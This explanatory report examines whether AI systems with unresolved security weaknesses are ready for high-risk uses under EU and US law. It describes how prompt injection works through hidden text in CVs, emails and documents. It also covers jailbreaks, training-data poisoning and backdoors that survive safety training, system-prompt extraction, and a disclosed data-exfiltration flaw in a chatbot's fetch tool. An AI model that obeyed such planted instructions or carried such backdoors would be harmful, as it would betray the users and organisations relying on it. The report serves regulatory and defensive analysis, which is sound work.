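# Whether AI technologies with unsolved security weaknesses are ready for high-risk uses

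## Why some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk uses

Hospitals, employers, banks and the operators of critical infrastructure are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a failure can leave people injured, out of work or without a loan. The European Union's AI Act classes many of these uses as high-risk and requires the AI products used for them to withstand attack. Some of the most capable AI, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has security weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to remove. A technology is ready for a high-risk use when the risk that remains after safeguards is small enough to accept. In 2023 researchers at the European Commission suggested that some AI technologies might not be ready for high-risk uses.

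### Models, systems and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeatedly estimates which token is likely to come next and adds one until the answer is complete. It processes a developer's instructions, a user's question and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of tokens.

Developers train a model to make that estimate instead of writing the rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this training. In pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,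 developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and train it to refuse harmful requests.

A model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, so engineers cannot fix a security weakness by finding and correcting a faulty line of code. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software.

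The model is only one part of the product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may also contain a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input), and a store of documents from which software retrieves passages for the model. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, an attacker who takes over a bank's chatbot can do far more harm if the chatbot can move money than if it only explains opening hours.

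An AI agent takes actions by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software around the model sends it a prompt, interprets the output as a choice of tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the next prompt. This loop repeats with little human involvement until the task is done. Each pass can bring in text written by a stranger and can also change something outside the system. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run arbitrary code or steal data from the agent's environment.

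Many AI systems in high-risk uses don't include a language model. Predictive AI systems classify or score things. For example, one might estimate whether a borrower will default. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that predictive AI still dominated industrial applications. These systems also have their own security weaknesses.

### The main kinds of attack

AI systems are open to ordinary hacking, such as a break-in to the servers they run on, and also to attacks that exploit how a model learns from data and responds to input. In the second kind of attack, which is the concern here, the attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong results, obtain confidential information, or get it to do something its owner forbids.

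An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misjudges it. In one well-known case, a vision model classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Some of these attacks require only the ability to submit inputs and see the model's answers.

An attacker can manipulate a language model just by writing to it. In direct prompt injection, a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might word a request to a company's database assistant so that it runs commands the developer never meant to allow. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Jailbreaks succeed partly because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training. A model may be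 able to process a request in a rare language even though its refusal training included no similar examples.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material that the system will process, without ever accessing the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The victim is the person using the system. This kind of attack should worry high-risk users most, because so much of their work is processing documents from strangers, such as job applications, loan applications and referral letters. The attack can also spread. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that makes any email assistant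 processing it send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are building the model. The publisher of a training dataset may supply only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace their contents before anyone downloads them. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that this takes a few hundred malicious documents. An attacker can also release a model that already contains a backdoor. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive both a customer's further training and additional safety training, so a hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model could inherit one.

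The last main kind of attack extracts confidential data. Attackers may seek personal information in the training data, the system prompt, or the private documents that a system retrieves to answer questions. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues report, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. Other researchers got certain models to reveal email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.

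Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, uses "prompt injection" only for indirect attacks. The US taxonomy also uses it for direct attacks and treats a jailbreak as one type of direct attack. A success rate for "prompt injection" therefore means little unless readers know who supplied the malicious text and what the attacker wanted to achieve.

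### The Joint Research Centre's report

The doubt about readiness comes from *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published on 11 September 2023. The report covers the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the proposed Act and offers four guiding principles for meeting it.

The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it, so a weak model does not by itself put a system in breach. The provider must assess the system's risks, taking its design into account, to determine whether it is secure enough, and then choose measures to match those risks. Securing the system takes continuous work that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. However, techniques for securing AI models have not caught up with the attacks, and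 some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk use unless developers first deal with their security limitations.

Under these principles, according to the Joint Research Centre, a system with a vulnerable model can still comply if its provider mitigates the risks through measures "not exclusively deployed at AI model level". However, the centre concluded that compliance might be infeasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies without new controls of proven effectiveness. Effectiveness is hard to prove because a filter that stops last year's attacks may not stop an attacker who has studied it.

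The report carries limited authority. The researchers analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the law that the EU later adopted, and their report does not state the Commission's official position. They also wrote it less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few organisations used AI agents. They concluded only that compliance "may" be infeasible for "some" systems. This conclusion is best treated as a hypothesis, and since 2023 researchers have gathered much more evidence to test it.

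### The argument and its opponents

The reasoning behind the hypothesis has four premises.

1. High-risk uses require a certain resilience against attack.
2. Some AI models have weaknesses that nobody can remove from the model itself.
3. For some systems built on such models, nobody has proved that any control outside the model makes up for the weakness.
4. Nobody should deploy a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

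Therefore, some systems should not go into use yet.

The word "yet" is included because the claims about weaknesses and controls are based on what is known now. The argument could stop applying to a system that has a new model design or a well-tested safeguard.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a successful attack would do serious harm. An attack on a model that drafts letters for a doctor to check may do little damage, while the same attack on an agent that changes prescriptions could kill someone. Whether a missing control makes the risk unacceptable therefore depends on the use, so the conclusion can apply only to particular systems in particular uses, not to language models in general. The second assumption is that whoever wants to deploy a system must show that it is safe enough, as a drug maker must for a new medicine. The argument needs this assumption because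 a control that nobody has shown to work may still work.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions that are supposed to set how resilient high-risk systems must be. If those provisions do not make clear how much resilience is enough, it is hard to say that a system falls short.

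Theoretical results support the claim that some weaknesses are permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space without enforced separation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar finding for jailbreaks, that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Practitioners have not solved prompt injection either. Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (June 2026) that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, had called it an "unresolved problem".

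But these proofs rule out only perfect security, which laws are unlikely to require, and the proof on prompt injection covers only one kind of design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other designs that might separate instructions from data more firmly, such as input blocks that the model can use for information but cannot treat as commands, though all of these are still research directions. Existing designs have also improved. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that prompt injection succeeded less often as training methods improved during 2025, so the weakness can be reduced even if it cannot be removed.

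The most active disagreement is over controls outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that developers must enforce the separation of instructions and data outside the model because they cannot enforce it inside. David C likewise recommends conventional software that restricts what a system can do, whatever the model's output, and points to designs from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. If such controls work well enough for a given use, the argument that the technology is not ready fails for that use.

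Some outside controls are more promising than others. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model, cannot make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, so the wrapper leaves unchanged prompts that lie closer and closer to the border. Because its rewrites cannot change abruptly, it must also leave some prompt exactly on the border unchanged. The proof does not extend to systems with several components that can reject a suspicious prompt outright, and a high-risk application could well use such a system.

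Almost by definition, nobody should deploy a system with an unacceptable risk. The disagreement is over what counts as unacceptable and how long to wait for evidence. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of tolerable risk because it depends on the application. David C concludes that where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use ...". The closest thing to an objection is what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Holding a system back can also mean forgoing its benefits, since general-purpose AI is already proving useful in healthcare, one of the fields where a successful attack could do the most damage.

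## What the law counts as high-risk, and the security it asks for

The case against deploying some AI systems starts from the premise that high-risk uses require a certain resilience against attack. In the EU, that premise rests on the AI Act, where Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and Article 15 sets the security they need.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

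The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices or toys, and AI systems that are safety components of such products. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers uses named in Annex III of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. In employment, for example, the list includes tools that filter job applications but not tools that book meeting rooms.

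Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) names four kinds of work that can qualify for this exception: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, spotting departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparing material for a human assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their performance at work or their finances.

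This exception depends on how much a system influences a decision, not on who might tamper with it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, list turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task. A program that copies details from CVs into a database could therefore be exempt, even though it opens files from strangers and a hidden instruction in one of them could corrupt what the recruiter later reads.

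Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes that use. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

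The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Parliament voted on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

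Systems already in use when the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-screening tool before December 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Replacing a system's language model with a newer one would end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change.

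Some high-risk systems will also fall outside Article 15. The European Union's 2026 regulation moved machinery into the part of Annex I that includes civil aviation, where most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including those of Article 15, where the sector's own law protects people at least as well.

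### Legal risk and exposure to attack

A high-risk classification reflects how badly people could be harmed if a system fails, not how easily an attacker could make it fail. The ease of an attack depends mostly on who can supply the content the model processes.

Nannini and colleagues classify tools that read and rank applicants' CVs as high-risk under point 4 of Annex III, however the provider describes the technology. The exception in Article 6(3) does not apply, because ranking candidates means profiling them. Such a tool is also badly exposed to attack, since anyone can apply for a job and applicants have a motive to cheat by hiding text in their CVs. A successful attack gets a weak candidate an interview and may deprive a better one of the chance. The recruiter may notice the weak candidate at the interview but will probably never learn about the better one who missed out.

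A hospital might run a program on its own computers that measures tumours on images from its own scanner and shows the results to trained staff. The program is a medical device, and it is high-risk through the product route because EU rules require an outside assessor to check most diagnostic software. Yet few people could attack it. An outsider would have to break into the hospital's network, tamper with the model before the hospital installed it, or recruit a member of staff. An attack could do grave harm, but conventional security measures address much of the risk. Accidents are more likely to cause trouble. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine that changes the format of the images, so that they no longer resemble the training data. Many more people could attack the system if the hospital added a language model that reads referral letters, because anyone able to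 send a letter could then give the model input.

A credit-scoring model is high-risk under point 5 of Annex III. If it accepts only numbers and fixed categories, such as income, debts and missed payments, applicants have nowhere to write an instruction, so they cannot use prompt injection. They can still give false figures, or apply repeatedly to learn which answers raise the score, but the bank can check many of those answers against other records. Point 5 excludes systems that detect financial fraud, although professional fraudsters try to deceive them.

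The last case is an agent that a power company allows to restart services, change settings and install updates. It could do more damage than any of the others, yet it may not count as high-risk. The critical-infrastructure entry covers six uses, including electricity supply, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that it covers only safety components in all six. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the entry a "narrow gateway". European Commission guidance gives a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of one that qualifies.

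The European Union's 2026 regulation redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Whether the power company's agent qualifies therefore depends on how far its write access extends. It should count as a safety component if it can cut the supply to a hospital, even if its provider sells it as an efficiency tool, but probably not if it manages only staff accounts.

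That leaves a gap, because an attacker could hijack an agent that manages staff accounts and use it to create a login for the control room. If the agent broke down, nobody would be in danger, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions using valid permissions has arguably not failed or malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. In April 2026, before the new definition, Nannini and colleagues classed agents for IT operations as high-risk if they involve critical infrastructure, but the category is narrower than that label suggests.

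The power company might also buy a general-purpose agent and assign it a safety task itself. The company would then legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to tell the company about the agent's known limitations and ways of failing. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, however, that duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The company could then be responsible for securing an agent it knows very little about.

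### The security duty, clause by clause

Article 15(1) requires every high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Article 15(5), which details the cybersecurity requirement, first requires systems to be "resilient" against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, output or performance.

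The Act does not define resilience. In engineering, a resilient system keeps working or recovers when something goes wrong, so a system can be resilient even if someone can break into it. The rest of Article 15(5) fits this meaning, since it calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them, and a duty to resolve attacks makes sense only if some get through.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits indirect prompt injection well. An applicant who hides text in a CV is a third party, and the employer who invited the CV never authorised the applicant to instruct the model. Jailbreaks are harder to place, because the person typing is often a legitimate user. A nurse who talks a hospital's assistant into revealing a neighbour's medical record is allowed to use the system, but not for that purpose. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity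 problem because they exploit a weakness to get around safety constraints. This reading requires "unauthorised" to describe what a person does with the system. If the word describes only people who have no right to use the system, Article 15(5) gives no protection against insiders.

Vulnerabilities can be ordinary or specific to AI, and Nolte and colleagues propose a test for telling them apart. A vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. A CV tool's tendency to obey hidden commands is specific to AI, because a rule that counts years of experience would ignore them. A weak password on the recruiter's account is an ordinary vulnerability, because it would remain after the replacement. Article 15(5) covers both kinds.

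Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", meaning risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Nolte and colleagues take the circumstances to be any known or foreseeable ones that may affect cybersecurity. Exposure to attack therefore affects what security the law requires, although it plays no part in whether a system counts as high-risk. The hospital's tumour program may need careful checks on where its model came from but little protection against hostile images. The CV tool needs strong protection against hostile documents because the public sends it files every day.

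The Act then lists attacks that the solutions must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The list does not mention prompt injection. The closest entry is adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause the model "to make a mistake". A model that obeys an instruction planted in a CV has made a mistake from the recruiter's point of view, even though its developers trained it to follow instructions.

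"Model flaws" might cover prompt injection too, but Nolte and colleagues criticise the term as vague. It has no established counterpart in machine-learning research. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a coding error, whereas the other attacks on the list exploit models that are working properly. Nolte and colleagues recommend reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI, which would include prompt injection. They also regard the list as open-ended, so an attack missing from it can still fall under the general duty.

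### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(4) covers unintended problems. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This includes the example of the new X-ray machine, as well as systems that learn from their own biased outputs, which the provision specifically mentions.

The standard for errors and faults, "as resilient as possible", is stricter than the standard for attacks, "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because errors and faults are mainly within the provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are not. This explanation is only partly convincing, because some causes of error are outside the provider's control, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, and the provider controls what an attacker could do after taking over its system.

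With language models it is also hard to separate accidents from attacks. Suppose a doctor's referral letter says to disregard the earlier dosage, and the hospital's AI assistant treats the sentence as a command and changes the patient's record. This is an accident, so it falls under Article 15(4). If a malicious sender had written the same sentence, the incident would fall under Article 15(5), which sets a lower standard, even though the weakness in the model is the same.

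Nolte and colleagues also criticise this division on legal grounds. An older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include unintentional threats. The AI Act assigns those threats to robustness instead, yet it accepts certificates under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence that a system meets its cybersecurity duty. A provider could therefore rely on a certificate based on a different definition of cybersecurity from the AI Act's.

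The two duties also call for different measures. Article 15(4) requires technical and organisational measures against accidents, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions to attacks. This omission is odd, because staff training and rules about who approves an action can limit the harm from an attack. Nolte and colleagues point out that the law partly makes up for it by requiring deployers to take organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions.

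Robustness is also hard to measure. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on normal inputs with its accuracy on altered ones, so a provider can make its model look more robust by choosing a flattering measure of accuracy. The Act does not define what counts as performing "consistently". Researchers also usually test models, while Article 15 applies to whole systems. Nolte and colleagues propose assessing each component separately and combining the results, but this could miss dangers that arise only when components work together. For example, a model that sometimes follows hidden instructions can leak a company's files when connected to a program that sends emails, even though each may look acceptable alone.

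### Why agents fit the list badly

The attacks listed in Article 15(5) corrupt a model, distort its answers or extract confidential information from it. An attack on an agent does much of its damage through actions the agent has permission to take, often several in a row. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the security duties of system providers and deployers reflect traditional product and security risks and neglect the distinctive ways people misuse and exploit agents.

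They trace this to three assumptions behind the Act: that a system's boundaries can be drawn when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is clear. All three can fail if a deployer later connects an agent to a new database or another company's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the Act places relatively light duties on deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over what it can do.

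The technical literature supports them. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents that describes compromises spreading from one tool to the next, and agents doing harm using only permissions they legitimately hold. They also cite work on attacks that arise only between agents, which securing each agent separately does not stop. Examples include a jailbreak that passes from one agent to another and a coordinated attack in which every step looks innocent.

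Nannini and colleagues nevertheless think the general duty of resilience is broad enough to cover agents. In their view, it already obliges providers to restrict an agent's permissions outside the model, because the agent may not obey a line in the system prompt telling it not to delete files. This is compatible with the criticism from Gardhouse and colleagues, because a court could well hold that the general duty covers a hijacked agent even though a provider working through the list item by item would never think to test for one.

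Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts after deployment in ways nobody can trace. Their conclusion is about drift rather than attacks, but like the Joint Research Centre's hypothesis, it describes a kind of system that cannot comply until somebody supplies a missing control.

### How much resilience is enough

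On an absolute reading of Article 15(5), a system fails if anyone knows a way to break it. This reading has some support in the opening sentence, where high-risk systems "shall be resilient" without qualification. The word "appropriate" appears only later, to describe technical solutions. Nobody can eliminate current language models' vulnerability to prompt injection, so an absolute reading would keep them out of high-risk uses wherever an outsider's text could reach them. It could also exclude systems that contain no language model, such as the tumour program, because there is no complete defence against adversarial examples either.

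On a relative reading, a system complies if it is resilient enough for the risks of its use. The text supports this reading much better. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The lawmakers used stronger wording for accidents, where they wanted more. Article 8 requires the assessment to take into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain.

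There is also a practical argument against the absolute reading. Nolte and colleagues observe that nobody can anticipate every attack, and nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known one, because attackers adapt to each defence. The list of attacks in Article 15(5) also makes little sense on that reading. It calls for measures against adversarial examples, and these would be pointless if vulnerability to such attacks already kept a system off the market.

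The relative reading does not require perfect security, but it can still exclude a system. The more harm an attack could do, and the easier it is to attempt, the more resilience the provider must achieve. If no available control reduces the risk enough, the system fails Article 15.

The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. The law requires enough resilience for the particular use but doesn't set a numerical threshold. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to define the required level, and they leave specific thresholds to future work. Until somebody sets them, a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the same test results show that a system complies.

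### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

Many AI products will also have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. Under the Act as adopted, most duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for listed uses begin.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system can count as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must have proper processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the third condition,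 a manufacturer cannot use the rule to avoid dealing with attacks specific to AI. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. The European Union's 2026 regulation repeated the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act less than it first appears to. It excludes medical devices, so it doesn't cover the tumour program. It applies only to products placed on the market, so it doesn't cover a credit-scoring model that a bank builds for its own use. A CV tool that exists only as a website probably falls outside it too, because the law covers remote data processing only as part of a product. But if a vendor sells the power company's agent as software to install, the Cyber Resilience Act applies whether or not the agent is high-risk, which partly closes the gap in the AI Act.

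One of the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is that manufacturers put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in a document fits that definition and is already known. Read strictly, the requirement would prohibit the sale of any product that is open to prompt injection.

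But the law calls a vulnerability "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions, which depends on the whole product. If a program can only summarise one person's emails, a hostile email might distort a summary, which could matter a lot in some jobs and very little in others. If the program can also send emails, and researchers have shown that a hostile message makes it forward the whole inbox, the manufacturer knows of an exploitable vulnerability and should not sell the program until that attack no longer works.

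The definition includes any "susceptibility" and does not mention databases. It therefore does not support the more lenient view that only specific flaws recorded in a public database count, which would always exclude a general weakness such as prompt injection. The strict view also has a problem, because the requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the law's general standard is a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. The most defensible position is that a manufacturer may sell a product open to prompt injection if it can show that a successful injection would gain the attacker little in practice. No court has ruled on this because the requirement is not yet in force.

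### Medical devices in the United States

The United States applies a similar standard to medical devices but uses a different test for which ones are covered. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer must maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, supply a list of its software components, and plan how to find and handle vulnerabilities after sale.

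"Reasonable assurance" is a relative standard, much like the one in Article 15. But the US rule applies to a device partly because an attacker might be able to reach it, whereas the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk without considering whether an attacker could reach it. This difference may be small in practice, because the Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the US rule, interprets the ability to connect so broadly that a USB port can be enough. The tumour program would therefore probably need to comply.

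Section 524B also requires manufacturers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. This works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can usually write a patch. But if a device contains a language model that reads referral letters, no patch will guarantee that the model never follows instructions in a letter.

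## Flaws that can be patched and limits that cannot

Engineers eventually patch most security weaknesses. The case for keeping some AI systems out of high-risk uses depends on the premise that certain models have weaknesses nobody can remove from the model itself. The two main candidates are prompt injection and poisoning.

### Vulnerabilities, classes and inherent limits

An ordinary vulnerability is a specific mistake in one product. Engineers can find the cause, fix it and check that the attack no longer works. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes one in the tool that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, uses to fetch web pages. An attacker might try to steal private information by getting the tool to include it in a web address, so Anthropic let the tool visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Ayush Paul discovered that it would also follow links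 on pages it had already fetched, and used this to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's ability to follow those links.

A class of vulnerability is a set of flaws with the same cause. Engineers can fix one flaw and leave the rest, and the class disappears only if somebody finds a way to remove the cause. Prompt injection is at least a class. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* notes that individual attacks are easy to prevent once people know about them, but that the supply of new ones is endless. In one case Willison reports, hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but no mitigation covered every version of the attack.

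An inherent limit follows from how a technology works. The failure of many patches does not prove that a weakness is inherent, because someone may still find a way to fix its root cause. Stronger evidence would be a cause that engineers can identify in the design, experiments linking that cause to successful attacks, and the failure of fixes aimed at it. A mathematical proof also helps if its assumptions match the real product. Even then, the limit may apply to one design rather than the whole technology, just as exhaust is inherent to petrol engines but not to all cars.

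### The comparison with SQL injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection is probably an inherent limit. He starts with SQL injection, an attack known for nearly 30 years. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to databases. If a website puts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it, perhaps handing over every customer's details.

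Parameterised queries fix SQL injection at its root. The developer writes the command in advance, with blanks for the visitor's words, and sends those words separately. The database then treats anything in a blank as a value to store or look up, never as a command. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

This step of the argument is sound, but the fix works because the database never has to interpret the visitor's words. A recruiter wants a language model to interpret a CV, so the same fix would make the model useless for that task.

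The buffer overflow, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code, may be a closer precedent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* recounts that engineers took about three decades to contain it with layered defences, and that programming languages that prevent the mistake finally eliminated it. A weakness can therefore last for decades and still depend on a design that engineers can replace.

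A database handles data differently from instructions, but a language model processes everything in its prompt the same way, by predicting the next token. David C therefore concludes that the model enforces no security boundary between data and instructions.

That conclusion does not follow from next-token prediction alone. Developers put tags around each passage to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and the model's predictions can depend on those tags. Training could in principle make the tags decisive, but only experiments can show whether it has.

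Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran such experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The model's internal activity depended on how a passage sounded and hardly at all on its labelled source.

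This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Forged passages in the style of a model's reasoning got models to comply with harmful requests 61% of the time, compared with 10% for the same arguments in a neutral style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Ye and colleagues identify a cause and link it to successful attacks. But they go too far in concluding that the boundary does not exist inside the model, because the tags had a small effect. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, its score as user text fell in three models, though only to between 79% and 88%. Better training might strengthen even a very weak boundary.

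Finally, David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

His prediction is more cautious than that label. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable, but says scientists do not know how much of it is inherent and how much comes from training. OpenAI sells AI agents and so has an interest in playing the problem down, but its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

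### Training models to rank instructions by source

One reply to David C is that developers can teach a model an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from documents or web pages has no authority. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a 2024 paper showed that training on invented conflicts between instructions makes models more robust. Researchers are still refining the method, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training frontier models this way.

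A related method, StruQ, places data between special markers that outsiders cannot insert, and trains the model to ignore any instructions between them. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), known attacks written by hand succeeded against StruQ models almost 0% of the time, but attacks optimised by a program succeeded about 60% of the time. The markers were still genuine, but training had only made the model tend to ignore instructions between them, and the optimised attacks found inputs for which it did not.

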